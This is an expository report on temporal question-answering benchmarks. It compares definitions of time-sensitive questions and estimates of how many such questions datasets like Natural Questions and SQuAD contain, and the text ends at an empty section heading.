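# Temporal question-answering benchmarks, and why standard datasets hold few time-sensitive questions

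## How question-answering datasets are built and used

Question answering is the task of returning a correct answer to a question in ordinary language, and researchers have long used it to test AI systems. A question-answering dataset is a fixed list of questions, each with one or sometimes several recorded answers, called gold answers, against which researchers mark a system's responses. A dataset that many research groups use to compare systems is called a benchmark. Some questions, such as "Who is the US president?", have different correct answers on different dates, but the gold answers stay as the dataset's builders recorded them. Researchers have built temporal benchmarks around such questions. General-purpose datasets, which remain in heavy use, contain comparatively few of them, though the number depends on what one counts as time-sensitive.

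A typical item has a question, a source passage and a gold answer. *TyDi QA* (Clark, Choi and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with the question "What are the types of matter?" Its passage, from a Wikipedia article, includes the sentence "Four states of matter are observable in everyday life: solid, liquid, gas, and plasma." The gold answer is that list of four. The next sentence mentions further states, such as glass and liquid crystal, so a reader could fairly object that four is too few. The objection doesn't affect the score, which measures agreement with the answer an annotator chose on a particular day from a particular text.

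### Where the questions come from

Some dataset builders start with a passage and have people write questions about it. For the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) hired crowdworkers (people who do short paid tasks online) to read paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles. The workers wrote up to five questions on each paragraph and highlighted the words that answered them. For a paragraph on rainfall, one worker wrote "What causes precipitation to fall?", with the gold answer "gravity".

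For *HotpotQA*, Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) gave crowdworkers two Wikipedia paragraphs at a time and told them to write a question that needed both. Researchers call such questions multi-hop. The paper's example is "when was the singer and songwriter of Radiohead born?", which requires identifying Thom Yorke and then looking up his birthday.

Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017) built *TriviaQA* from about 95,000 questions that quiz enthusiasts had already written for other people to enjoy. They gathered the questions, with their answers, from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites, and only then searched the web and Wikipedia for documents containing the answers.

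Several datasets take their questions from search engines, whose users, unlike quiz writers and SQuAD's crowdworkers, usually don't know the answer before they write the question. Berant, Chou and colleagues (2013) released the oldest of these, WebQuestions, with *Semantic Parsing on Freebase from Question-Answer Pairs*. Its questions come from Google Suggest, which completes queries as people type them, and its answers come from Freebase, a public database of facts. For *MS MARCO*, Bajaj, Campos and colleagues (2016) sampled questions from the logs of Microsoft's search engine Bing, and human editors wrote answers from the ten or so passages that Bing had returned for each. The dataset passed a million questions in 2018.

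*Natural Questions* (Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues, 2019), the dataset this report mentions most often, is built from anonymised Google queries. Before seeing any evidence, an annotator decided whether each query was a good question, roughly an unambiguous request for a fact. The annotator then received a Wikipedia page from the top five search results and marked a long answer, usually a paragraph, and a short answer within it, if the page had them. For "what color was john wilkes booth's hair", the short answer is "jet-black". Annotation took 80 seconds per query on average. For 51% of the queries, the annotator marked no answer, either because the question was bad or because the page did not answer it.

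Many papers use a trimmed version of Natural Questions. In *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering*, Lee, Chang and Toutanova (2019) kept only the questions with a short answer of at most five tokens (words or pieces of words) and removed the Wikipedia pages, so a system has to find its own evidence. This version, now called NQ-Open, has 3,610 test questions. Scores reported on "Natural Questions" are often for this version, which can explain why two papers describe the dataset differently.

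*BoolQ* (Clark, Lee and colleagues, 2019) used nearly the same procedure as Natural Questions to collect yes-or-no Google queries, such as "Are there blue whales in the Atlantic Ocean?", and paired each with a Wikipedia paragraph that answers it. About 3,000 of its 16,000 questions come from the training set of Natural Questions.

TyDi QA covers eleven languages, and its questions come from annotators rather than search logs. Annotators read the first 100 characters of a Wikipedia article and wrote a question that the excerpt did not answer and whose answer they wanted to know. The question could be only loosely related to the excerpt. In the paper's example, an annotator reads that an apple is a fruit and asks what disease Steve Jobs died of.

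The remaining four datasets are more artificial or borrow from those above. *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (2020) describes how the multi-hop questions in 2WikiMultihopQA were made by applying logical rules to Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia. MuSiQue (2022) combines existing single-hop questions into chains of two to four, according to *STEPER* (2025), a paper on training models to answer in steps. Lin, Hilton and Evans wrote the questions in TruthfulQA (2022) themselves, targeting popular misconceptions to test how often language models repeat human falsehoods. SelfAware (2023) mixes unanswerable questions with ordinary ones to test whether a model recognises questions it cannot answer. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) traces SelfAware's material to SQuAD, TriviaQA and HotpotQA.

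| Dataset | Year | Source of the questions | Source of the gold answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebQuestions | 2013 | Google Suggest | Freebase |
| SQuAD | 2016 | Crowdworkers reading a Wikipedia paragraph | The same paragraph |
| MS MARCO | 2016 | Bing search logs | Editors, from web passages |
| TriviaQA | 2017 | Trivia and quiz-league websites | The same websites |
| HotpotQA | 2018 | Crowdworkers reading two Wikipedia paragraphs | The same paragraphs |
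| Natural Questions; NQ-Open | 2019 | Google queries | Annotators, from a Wikipedia page |
| BoolQ | 2019 | Google queries calling for yes or no | Annotators, from a Wikipedia page |
| TyDi QA | 2020 | Annotators, after a short Wikipedia prompt | Annotators, from a Wikipedia page |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 2020 | Logical rules over Wikidata | Wikidata and Wikipedia |
| MuSiQue | 2022 | Chains of existing single-hop questions | The existing questions |
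| TruthfulQA | 2022 | The dataset's authors | The dataset's authors |
| SelfAware | 2023 | Older datasets, plus unanswerable questions | The older datasets |

### How a system is marked

The simplest measure is exact match. Software checks whether the system's answer is identical to a gold answer, ignoring capitalization, punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the". The score is the percentage of questions for which the answers match.

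Exact match is harsh on answers that are right but longer or shorter than the gold answer, so Rajpurkar and colleagues also report F1, which gives partial credit for shared words. Precision is the share of the system's words that appear in the gold answer. Recall is the share of the gold answer's words that appear in the system's. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

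The SQuAD paper cites "monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough" as a typical disagreement between two human readers. Without "the", the longer answer has four words. If the system gives the shorter answer and the longer one is gold, precision is 2/2, recall is 2/4, and F1 is 0.67, whereas exact match would be zero. When a question has several gold answers, the scoring software keeps the highest F1 among them, and the dataset's score is the average over all questions.

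People do not get full marks on SQuAD either. Rajpurkar and colleagues marked one crowdworker's answer against the other workers' answers, as if it came from a system, and the human score on the test set was 77.0% by exact match and 86.8% by F1. They attributed most of the shortfall to inessential words like those above rather than to real disagreement about the answer.

Partial credit can rank an incomplete answer above a sensible one. If a system answers the question about matter with "solid, liquid and gas", every word is in the gold answer and only "plasma" is missing, so F1 is 0.89, higher than the score for "monsoon trough". One remedy is to record more gold answers. Joshi and colleagues accept any alias that Wikipedia lists for the thing the answer names. That helps with names, but it does little for answers written as sentences, which MS MARCO's editors were supposed to write.

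For this reason, researchers have begun using a language model as judge. They give the model the question, the gold answer and the system's answer, and instruct it to decide whether the two answers mean the same thing. The judge can accept "He had black hair" where the gold answer is "jet-black". It can also make mistakes, and its verdicts may change with the wording of the instruction. Like exact match and F1, this method usually treats the gold answer as correct by definition, and the judge only compares the system's answer with it.

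### Where a system gets its answers

Datasets like SQuAD and BoolQ pair each question with a passage that contains the information needed to answer it. In the test their builders intended, the system receives both. Researchers call this task reading comprehension. Users of a chatbot or search engine rarely supply such a passage, so researchers also test systems on the question alone, which a system can answer in two ways.

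Closed-book answering relies only on what the model learned in training, so it can't draw on anything written after the training cutoff, the date at which the collection of training text stopped. In retrieval-based answering, the system first looks up documents and then uses them to answer. Lee and colleagues describe an early version that splits English Wikipedia into about 13 million blocks of text. One component scores every block for its relevance to the question, a second reads the five best blocks and scores the phrases in them as possible answers, and the system returns the phrase with the highest combined score. It answered 33.3% of the NQ-Open test questions correctly by exact match, compared with 26.5% when a standard keyword search retrieved the blocks. Both figures are low by later standards.

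Lee and colleagues searched the English Wikipedia as it stood on 20 December 2018. A frozen copy like this, called a snapshot, lets another team search the same text in the same way years later and get comparable results. To compare against an earlier system, they used that system's snapshot, from December 2016. *It's High Time* (Piryani, Abdallah and colleagues, 2025), a survey of question answering that involves time, distinguishes a snapshot, which gives one view of the world at one moment, from a collection of dated documents spread over many years. Its example of such a collection is a *New York Times* archive of 1.8 million articles from 1987 to 2007, in which the same fact can appear at several stages of its history.

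A single test can involve several dates that nobody has matched. Annotators recorded the gold answers at one time, the snapshot comes from another, the model's training cutoff is a third, and the researcher may run the test years after all of them. These differences don't matter for questions whose answers never change, such as what colour John Wilkes Booth's hair was.

### Testing on a fixed list

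Offline evaluation means scoring a system on a fixed set of questions with gold answers, rather than observing how it does with live users. It is cheap, and it makes systems comparable because they all answer the same questions and are marked the same way. Builders usually divide a dataset into a training set, a development set for tuning, and a test set for the final score. Kwiatkowski and colleagues kept their 7,842 test items out of the public release. Many researchers evaluate on only a sample of a dataset. The experiments in *STEPER*, for example, used 500 questions drawn at random from the validation set of each of HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue.

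Researchers also have reason to keep using an old dataset, because a new system's score is most informative when compared with earlier systems' scores on the same questions. *KGCaRe* (2026) presents a method that answers complex questions by building a network of facts from text, and tests it in part on 500 questions from HotpotQA, which was then eight years old. Jiang and colleagues found that Natural Questions and TruthfulQA were each cited more than 1,000 times in 2024, and that nobody had systematically updated either dataset.

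SelfAware, a dataset from 2023, includes the question "What is the most populated country in the world?" and gives China as the gold answer. When Jiang and colleagues checked it in 2025, the correct answer was India. Exact match, F1, and a language model that compares each answer with the gold one would therefore all score "China" as correct and "India" as wrong. How much such questions distort a dataset's overall score depends on how many it contains. Researchers' counts differ, partly because they disagree about which questions to include.

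## What makes a question time-sensitive

Researchers use "time-sensitive" for two kinds of question. A time-specified question names a time, and changing that time would change the answer. For example, the answer to "Which team did LeBron James play for in 2007?" is the Cleveland Cavaliers, but for 2012 it would be the Miami Heat. The correct answer to a mutable question, such as "Who is the US president?", depends on the question date, which is the date on which someone asks it. An evergreen question has the same correct answer whenever anyone asks it.

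An evergreen question is the opposite of a mutable one, but it can still be time-sensitive in the broad sense that covers both kinds. The LeBron James question is an example, since nothing that happens now can change where he played in 2007. Papers tend to use "time-sensitive" for only one of the two kinds, and a few use it for something else. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Temporal Dimensions in Natural Language Queries* (Lauriola, 2026) found that earlier papers had also used "time sensitivity" to mean a model's ability to handle expressions of time, or the presence of such an expression in a question.

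### Questions that name a time

Chen, Wang and Wang (2021), in *A Dataset for Answering Time-Sensitive Questions*, introduced a dataset called TimeQA and set three conditions for a time-sensitive question:

- (a) it contains a time specifier, such as "in 2007" or "before 2010";
- (b) modifying the specifier changes the answer;
- (c) answering requires temporal reasoning, which means working out how the time in the question relates to the times in a text.

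Condition (b) must mean that at least one modification changes the answer, not that every one does. LeBron James played for the Cavaliers from 2003 to 2010, so replacing 2007 with 2008 doesn't change the answer.

The modified question also has to make sense. Chen and colleagues reject "What is the title of the last Harry Potter novel in 2007" because "last Harry Potter" already implies 2007, which makes the year redundant. But the question fails only if "last" means "final", since replacing 2007 with 2005 then produces a question with a false premise and no answer. If "last" means "most recent", the 2005 version has an answer, *Harry Potter and the Half-Blood Prince*, and the question passes.

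Condition (c) is the doubtful one, because whether a question meets it depends on the passage as well as the question. Chen and colleagues use it to exclude questions from SQuAD, whose time phrases usually come straight from the passage, so a reader can find the answer by matching words. The LeBron James question meets the condition if the passage is a list that includes "Cleveland Cavaliers (2003–2010)", since a reader must see that 2007 falls between the two dates. It fails if the passage is a match report beginning "In 2007, James led the Cavaliers to the Finals", since the date is already there to match. In closed-book testing, where there is no passage, it's hard to say what the condition means.

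TimeQA's division into easy and hard questions also depends on which dates the source article states. TimeQA labels a question easy when its time specifier matches the start or end of the period during which a fact held, since articles tend to state those dates, and hard when the specifier falls inside the period. This is a reasonable assumption about the typical article, but a season-by-season biography would make many of the hard questions easy to answer.

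Lauriola, by contrast, treats the reasoning a question needs as a property of the question itself. His types include arithmetic ("How old is Lady Gaga?") and resolution, which means finding the date of a named event ("Who was the CEO of Microsoft when Windows 95 launched?"). He labels "Who won the FIFA World Cup in 2018?" as needing no temporal reasoning, so it would fail condition (c) whatever passage came with it. These labels describe the most natural way to reach an answer, but a text can always make that reasoning unnecessary, for instance by stating Lady Gaga's current age. Condition (c) therefore describes a test item, meaning a question plus any text that comes with it. Conditions (a) and (b) are enough to define a time-specified question.

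### Questions whose answer depends on the date

*SituatedQA* (Zhang and Choi, 2021) defines a question as time-dependent if there are two dates on which it should get different answers. The answer to "How many seasons are there for American Horror Story?" was 9 on 13 September 2017 and 10 on 18 September 2019. The answer to "Who made the most three point shots in the NBA?" was Reggie Miller in 2005 and Ray Allen in 2014. The definition excludes dates on which a question's premise fails, such as dates before Google was founded for a question about who runs it.

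Taken literally, the definition makes a question time-sensitive if its answer has changed even once. In practice, the label depends on what annotators know. Zhang and Choi give the example of the capital of Kazakhstan, since annotators can't tell whether it has changed without knowing some of the country's history. Three people labeled each question yes, maybe or no, and Zhang and Choi discarded the 11% on which all three disagreed or most chose "maybe". Agreement was decent but far from perfect, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.62, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. One question that lowered agreement was "what is the cause of smog in china?", which requires expert knowledge.

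The two kinds of question are closely related, and three words are enough to turn one into the other. "Who went number 1 in the WNBA draft?", about the yearly intake of new players to the US women's basketball league, is mutable, with a new answer each year. Zhang and Choi append a date to get "Who went number 1 in the WNBA draft as of 2017?" The answer is Kelsey Plum, and it will be Kelsey Plum for anyone who asks from then on. Replace 2017 with 2016 and the answer is Breanna Stewart. So the new question names a time, and changing that time changes the answer, which makes it time-specified. In general:

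answer to [question + "as of 2017"], asked on any later date = answer to [question], asked in 2017

Each mutable question thus corresponds to many time-specified ones, one for every date. The conversion also works in reverse. Dropping "in 2007" from the LeBron James question and putting it in the present tense gives a mutable question. Evergreen questions can't be converted this way because adding a year doesn't affect the answer, as in "Who won WW2 as of 2017?" and the Harry Potter question.

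A question that specifies a year can still have more than one answer. "Who is the US president as of 2017?" has two, Barack Obama until 20 January and Donald Trump afterwards.

A question can also be both time-specified and mutable. "Who won the NBA championship 5 years ago?", an example from Lauriola, specifies a time, and changing 5 to 6 changes the answer. But the season it refers to also depends on when the question is asked.

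### Choosing a window

Lauriola's definition is the most formal of the three. He writes ψ(q, t) for the set of all answers to question q that are correct at time t. It is a set because some requests, such as "Tell me a joke", have many correct responses. A question is time-sensitive if there are two times t′ and t″ for which

ψ(q, t′) ≠ ψ(q, t″)

So far this is Zhang and Choi's definition, but with sets of answers instead of single answers. Lauriola then adds a time window, which the evaluator chooses. A question is time-sensitive in that window if ψ changes during it, and evergreen otherwise.

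Almost any answer can change over a long enough period. "What's the biggest country in Europe?" might have a different answer in the distant future. Evaluators usually care more about recent changes, such as those since a model's training, than about changes thirty years ago.

Whether a question is evergreen or mutable can depend on the time window. Kazakhstan moved its capital from Almaty to Akmola in 1997, renamed the city Astana in 1998 and Nur-Sultan in 2019, and restored the name Astana in 2022. "What is the capital of Kazakhstan?" is therefore evergreen in a window from 2000 to 2018 but mutable in one from 2000 to 2026. A count of mutable questions is incomplete without its time window, which few published counts include.

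#### Anchors

Lauriola also classifies how a question refers to time. He uses "anchor" to mean the period that a question is about, and distinguishes five cases.

| Anchor | What it means | Lauriola's example |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | The question states a date or range | "S&P500 December 2020" |
| Implicit | The question names a period without dating it | "Population Europe during WW2" |
| Dynamic | The period moves with the question date | "Weather last week" |
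| None | The answer needs no particular period | "calories in a cucumber" |
| Irrelevant | The question mentions a time that adds no constraint | "How tall is Mount Everest today" |

A dynamic anchor can be implicit, as in "Average salary in HK", which means the same as "average salary in HK today". A time word is not always an anchor, since "tomorrow" in "Who plays The Day After Tomorrow" is part of a film title. Any method that finds time-sensitive questions by searching for time words will therefore miss questions like the first and wrongly include questions like the second.

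Papers define these categories differently. *TRAVELER* (2025), a benchmark for reasoning about time, uses "implicit" for both "Christmas 2023", which a reader can date from general knowledge, and "yesterday", which depends on when someone says it. Lauriola would call "yesterday" dynamic.

Lauriola suggests checking whether a question's anchor moves instead of comparing answers. The two tests can disagree, as with "What was the capital of France last year?", whose anchor moves every January but whose answer stays the same. Comparing answers is the sounder test, because the answer is what a benchmark records. Anchors are easier to judge, though, since a reader needs only the question's wording. When Lauriola had a language model label questions and checked 200 of them himself, he agreed with it on 93.0% of anchor labels but only 82.5% of time-sensitivity labels. He was the only checker, so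 these figures are rough, but the gap is consistent with anchors being easier to judge.

#### How often, how recently, how long

Mutable questions differ in how often their answers change, which Lauriola calls volatility. He measures it by counting the distinct sets of correct answers within the window. A question is live if its answer changes almost continuously, like the price of Bitcoin. Other questions have high or low volatility, depending on whether the count exceeds a threshold that the evaluator picks. With a one-year window and a threshold of 52, "high" means more than about one change a week. A separate label, recurrent, marks answers that change on a schedule, such as Microsoft's quarterly results. The count misses changes back to an earlier answer. For example, Kazakhstan's capital changed its name twice between 2018 and 2026 but had only two names in that time.

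Answer age is how long the current answer has been correct, and it can change while the question's volatility stays the same. Apple launched new iPhones on 9 September 2024. Someone who asked for the latest iPhone on 8 September could rely on year-old information, while someone who asked on 10 September needed information from the day before.

Expiration is how long the current answer will stay correct. People can know this in advance for some questions, such as "Who won the FIFA World Cup?", whose answer lasts until the next tournament, but not for others, such as how many hurricanes have hit Florida in the last decade. Lauriola adds a class for answers that will surely change at an unknown time, such as the holder of the most Olympic gold medals.

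The rate at which a question's answer changes can itself vary, which a single figure for volatility doesn't capture. Piryani, Mert and Jatowt (2026), in *How often do Answers Change?*, sort questions into twelve classes by the expected time until the answer changes, from "within an hour" to "never". They also mark each question as stationary or non-stationary, depending on whether its class stays the same over time. "Who is leading the Olympic medal table?" is non-stationary because the answer can change several times a day during the Games but doesn't change between them.

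The dataset's labels deserve some caution. A language model was asked for each question's class 13 times, and if its replies differed, the question was marked non-stationary, even when other models had judged it stationary. Differing replies might only show that the model was unsure. Six graduate students later labelled 240 of the questions, each shown with a short description of the circumstances. Their majority label matched the dataset's class 76% of the time, or 81% counting neighbouring classes as matches.

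### Seven hard examples

The table below applies the definitions to borderline questions, with "Yes" marking those that count as time-sensitive. Chen and colleagues rejected the Harry Potter question, and Lauriola labelled the anchors of the two WW2 questions, the Everest question and the World Cup question. The other entries follow from the definitions.

| Question | Chen and colleagues | Zhang and Choi | Lauriola | Kind |
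|---|---|---|---|---|
| "What is the title of the last Harry Potter novel in 2007" | No: the year is redundant | No | No | Evergreen |
| "Who won WW2" | No: it names no time | No | No; no anchor | Evergreen |
| "Population Europe during WW2" | Yes, if "during WW2" is a time specifier | No | No; implicit anchor | Time-specified, evergreen |
| "How tall is Mount Everest today" | No, unless the answer must be exact | No, unless the answer must be exact | No, unless the answer must be exact; irrelevant anchor | Evergreen |
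| "Who won the FIFA World Cup in 2018?" | Yes, if the text calls for reasoning | No | No; explicit anchor | Time-specified, evergreen |
| "How old is Lady Gaga?" | No: it names no time | Yes | Yes, if the window includes her birthday; dynamic anchor | Mutable |
| "What is the capital of Kazakhstan?" | No: it names no time | Yes | Depends on the window; dynamic anchor | Mutable |

No question in the table is time-sensitive under both Chen and colleagues' definition and Zhang and Choi's. Two research groups, each using one of these definitions, could search the same dataset for time-sensitive questions and produce lists that hardly overlap.

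"Who won WW2" is about a single event with one outcome. "Population Europe during WW2" is about a quantity that has a value in every year, and "during WW2" specifies which years. Replacing "WW2" with "WW1" in the second question changes the answer, as condition (b) requires. Chen and colleagues give only dates as examples of time specifiers, so whether the name of an event counts is a matter of taste. Excluding it seems odd, since "from 1939 to 1945" would certainly count.

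Lauriola labels the World Cup question evergreen, but the formula makes it time-sensitive over any window that includes the July 2018 final, because ψ was empty before the final and contained France afterwards. The label makes sense only for question dates after the final. Zhang and Choi handle this more neatly by excluding dates on which the premise fails.

### Slow changes and corrected facts

The accepted answer to a question can also change because of better measurement. In December 2020, Nepal and China announced a new official height for Everest of 8,848.86 metres, 86 centimetres more than the figure Nepal had been using. The figure changed because surveyors had measured the mountain more accurately, not because it had suddenly grown.

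Lauriola uses ulcers as an example of how widely accepted answers shift over long periods. Doctors once linked ulcers to stress and spicy food, an idea that researchers debunked in the 1980s. But his ψ contains correct answers, which he describes as the output of an oracle, and the correct answer has not changed. Most stomach ulcers came from a bacterium or from anti-inflammatory painkillers in 1970, as they do now. On the strict definition, the question "What causes stomach ulcers?" is therefore evergreen, and anyone who recorded "stress" as the gold answer was wrong.

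Jiang and colleagues count a question as time-sensitive if it has a verifiable factual answer that can change "due to events, leadership, scientific progress, or changing data". Scientific progress covers questions such as what causes ulcers, and changing data covers questions such as how tall Everest is. This definition suits their purpose of finding outdated gold answers, which penalize a system for giving the current answer whether the world changed or only people's knowledge of it. It is too broad for counting questions whose true answer depends on when they are asked.

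A single word can make a question time-sensitive. The answer to "What is the largest known star?" can change because it depends on what astronomers know at the time. Without "known", the question has an answer that barely changes in a human lifetime, although people may be wrong about it.

Another open question is how slowly an answer can change before the question stops counting as time-sensitive. *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?* (Pletenev, Marina and colleagues, 2025) presents 4,757 questions labelled evergreen or mutable. Its guidelines told annotators that, in most fields, a fact unchanged for 20 to 30 years is established and so evergreen. They made an exception for astronomy, where the record for the largest known star changed quite recently. But the prompt given to language models for the same task defined a mutable question as one whose answer typically changes within several years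 or less. A fact that changes about every fifteen years meets neither the first rule's test for evergreen nor the second's test for mutable.

An answer's past stability is also a poor guide to its future stability. In 2020 the guideline would have classed SelfAware's question about the most populated country as evergreen, because China had held that place for far longer than 30 years, even though demographers had long predicted that India would overtake it. Lauriola's expiration handles this case better because it concerns how long the answer will last.

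Pletenev and colleagues publish many of their labels, and some pairs are hard to defend. They label the area of Liechtenstein evergreen but the length of the Amazon mutable, presumably because geographers still disagree about where the Amazon begins. Labels can also go out of date, as answers do. "How many works has Stephen King written?" is mutable while he is alive but, posthumous books aside, will become evergreen when he dies.

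### Ambiguity and temporal common sense

An ambiguous question has more than one reasonable interpretation. In *Diversity is Not Ambiguity*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) define a question as ambiguous if some of its valid answers cannot all be true under a single interpretation. "What is the capital of Georgia?" is ambiguous because the answer could be Tbilisi or Atlanta, depending on which Georgia is meant. "Where is the Colosseum?" isn't ambiguous, because Rome, Italy and Europe are all true together.

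Researchers disagree about whether mutable questions, whose answers change over time, are ambiguous. "Who is the US president?" has conflicting answers, such as Barack Obama and Donald Trump, if the question date is left open. Zhang and Choi argue that people don't hear such a question as ambiguous, since they assume it is about the present, and that researchers should treat a missing date separately from an unclear meaning. Piryani, Mozafari and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Temporal Ambiguity in Questions*, instead treat mutable questions as a kind of ambiguous question.

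Fixing the date on which a question is asked separates questions that are only mutable, meaning their answer changes over time, from questions that leave the period open. A question that is only mutable then has one answer, as "Who is the US president?" does when asked today. "Who was the president of NBC Universal?", an example from the 2024 paper, still has more than one answer, because the past tense doesn't specify a period. "Who won the World Cup when it was held in South America?" also has more than one, because South American countries have hosted the tournament several times, with different winners.

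The detection method in that paper can't make this separation. It appends "as of" and a year to the question, usually trying years from 2000 to 2024, has a language model answer each version, and labels the question ambiguous if any two answers differ. That amounts to Zhang and Choi's definition with a fixed window. The paper acknowledges that the outcome depends heavily on the years tried and on the model's knowledge. The most accurate version of the method classified 65% of the questions correctly, compared with 52% for calling every question unambiguous.

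Knowing the question date doesn't always resolve ambiguity about time. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) gives an example from a dataset of questions about stories. After a story about an accident, "What was everyone doing?" could mean before the accident or after it. A question can also become ambiguous as time passes. The survey *It's High Time*, by Piryani and colleagues, gives the example "What caused the economic crisis during Trump's presidency?", which could refer to only one presidency until his second began in January 2025.

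Temporal common sense is an ability of the answerer rather than a property of the question. Lauriola describes it as the ability to infer knowledge about time that speakers take for granted. A reader uses it to turn "during WW2" into 1939 to 1945. TimeQA's annotators were allowed to use it to infer that someone who went to university in 1987 graduated in 1991, which assumes a four-year degree. Evergreen questions can require it, as "Which takes longer, brushing your teeth or growing a beard?" does, while a time-specified question such as "Who won the FIFA World Cup in 2018?" may not.

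## How many time-sensitive questions the standard datasets contain

Zhang and Choi found that about one in six questions in NQ-Open, the trimmed version of Natural Questions, has an answer that changes over time. Yet researchers often treat general-purpose datasets as if time played no part in them. For example, *Temporal Information Retrieval via Time-Specifier Model Merging* (2025), a paper on finding documents for questions about particular times, uses two temporal datasets, including TimeQA, and uses Natural Questions and MS MARCO to represent "non-temporal" search.

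Published estimates of the share of time-sensitive questions vary widely. For Natural Questions alone, they range from under 5% to 18%, mostly because researchers counted different things, and partly because they used different samples and labelling methods.

Two of the counts come from work on ambiguity. Min, Michael and colleagues (2020) had crowdworkers search Wikipedia for every plausible answer to 14,042 NQ-Open questions to build the AmbigNQ dataset for *AmbigQA*. They then sorted a sample of the ambiguous questions by cause, one of which was time. Lee and colleagues (2026) reused 2,000 AmbigNQ questions in *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* and discarded those whose answers change over time.

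| Counted by | What they counted | Method | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Questions with a time specifier | People read the questions; sample size not given | Natural Questions: under 5% |
| Zhang and Choi | Questions that contain a year | Search for year expressions | NQ-Open: 5.1% |
| Zhang and Choi | Questions that use words like "previously" or "last" to ask for an earlier answer | Not described | NQ-Open: 4.1% |
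| Zhang and Choi | Mutable questions | Three crowdworkers per question | NQ-Open: 16.5% |
| Zhang and Choi | "Yes" labels, meaning the answer changes | The same crowdworkers; training questions only | Natural Questions, answer in a passage: 11.1%; Natural Questions, answer in a table: 41.6%; WebQuestions: 29.9%; TyDi QA, English: 23.5%; MS MARCO: 13.6% |
| Min and colleagues | Ambiguous questions whose ambiguity comes from time | 100 sampled questions | AmbigNQ: 13% of ambiguous questions |
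| Lee and colleagues | Questions discarded because the answer changes | Filtering of 2,000 questions | AmbigNQ: 16% |
| Jiang and colleagues | Questions whose factual answer can change | A language model; majority of three votes | TriviaQA: 2.22%; Natural Questions: 10.19%; SelfAware: 11.15%; BoolQ: 13.76%; TruthfulQA: 19.58% |
| Pletenev and colleagues | Mutable questions | A trained classifier; 500 questions per dataset | 2WikiMultihopQA: 0.1%; TriviaQA: 6%; HotpotQA: 10%; SQuAD: 12%; MuSiQue: 17%; Natural Questions: 18% |
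| Lauriola | Questions by volatility | A language model; 1,000 queries | MS MARCO: 81.2% evergreen, so 18.8% mutable |
| Lauriola | Questions by anchor | The same model and queries | MS MARCO: 16.4% dynamic, 2.3% explicit, 1.5% implicit |

### Naming a time and having a changing answer

The two figures for Natural Questions, under 5% and 18%, differ because the first counts questions that name a time and the second counts mutable questions. The dataset's question "what city is the next winter olympics in" belongs only in the second count.

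The best evidence that these figures don't conflict comes from Zhang and Choi, who made both counts on NQ-Open. They found a year in 5.1% of the questions, about what Chen and colleagues reported for time specifiers, and found that 16.5% were mutable, close to the 18% that Pletenev and colleagues got.

Few questions belong to both groups, because the answer to a question that names a year usually doesn't change. We can therefore add 5.1% and 16.5% to fairly estimate that about one in five NQ-Open questions is time-sensitive in the broad sense.

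A search for years, like any search for time words, finds time-specified questions only roughly. Lauriola's labels for MS MARCO give some idea of the error. An explicit date sets the period in 2.3% of the queries, and a named but undated period does so in another 1.5%, so about 3.8% are time-specified. Another 1.5% mention a time that adds nothing. Leaving aside the dynamic group, more than a quarter of the queries that mention a time would therefore be false hits in a search for time words.

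No comparable figure exists for datasets whose questions people wrote from passages or for quizzes. Chen and colleagues say that SQuAD, TriviaQA and WebQuestions all have a larger share of questions with time specifiers than Natural Questions, but they give no percentages. They add that the time is redundant in most of the TriviaQA and WebQuestions items, so those items aren't time-specified.

Their objection to SQuAD is that its passages make temporal reasoning unnecessary, but its questions can still be time-specified. SQuAD may therefore contain many more time-specified questions than Natural Questions does, so the "under 5%" figure can't be assumed to apply to it.

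### Mutable questions in Natural Questions

Three of the counts of mutable questions in Natural Questions nearly agree. Crowdworkers labeled 16.5% of questions mutable, and a trained classifier labeled 18%. Lee and colleagues discarded 321 of their 2,000 questions (16%). They kept another 28 that depend on time but have stable answers, which would raise the figure to 17.5% if included. These differences are too small to mean much, because the classifier's 18% comes from a sample of 500 questions, and chance alone could easily move it by three points in either direction.

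The 16.5% that Zhang and Choi report in their abstract is the share of questions whose answers depend on context, including the place where someone asks as well as the time. In an appendix, they say that "around 15%" of Natural Questions items depend on time. The two figures are close, probably because the dataset has few questions that depend on place. Annotators often rejected such questions as ambiguous.

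Jiang and colleagues' figure of 10.19% is harder to reconcile with the others, because their definition is the broadest and should produce the largest share.

One likely reason the estimate differs from Zhang and Choi's is that it is based on a different set of questions. Its 7,830 questions match the size of the full Natural Questions development set, whereas Zhang and Choi used NQ-Open. The full dataset includes bad questions and queries that take a paragraph to answer, and fewer of those have a definite factual answer that could change.

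The instructions to the language model may also have lowered the count. They begin by describing a time-sensitive question as one that "requires current or up-to-date knowledge". This description fits "Who is the US president?" better than it fits a question whose answer changes once in twenty years, which a crowdworker might still mark as changing.

#### The 13% from AmbigQA

Zhang and Choi cite Min and colleagues as finding that 13% of examples were ambiguous because of time, and argue that this understates the number of mutable questions. They are right, but the gap is larger than the citation suggests, because the 13% is almost certainly a share of ambiguous questions, not of all questions.

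Min and colleagues took 100 items at random from the AmbigNQ development data and listed the types of ambiguity in them. An item can have several types, and the shares of the six types add up to 121%. In that development data, however, 49% of the questions have only one answer. If the 100 items had included those questions in proportion, about 51 ambiguous items would have had to carry 121 labels between them, or more than two each. It's much more plausible that all 100 were ambiguous and that most had a single type. On that reading, the share of all questions is:

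13% × 51% ≈ 6.6%

The sample contained only 13 such questions, so the true figure is plausibly between about 4% and 11%, still well below 16.5%.

The shortfall comes from the crowdworkers' task. For "When does the new family guy season come out?", they wrote up to three dated versions of the question, covering the most recent events before 1 January 2018, and the question counted as ambiguous because it had several answers. A worker who took a question to be about the present, as people normally do, would record one answer, and the question would count as unambiguous. The AmbigQA figure therefore measures how often time led crowdworkers to give several answers, which is a poor proxy for how many questions have answers that change.

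### The totals in SituatedQA

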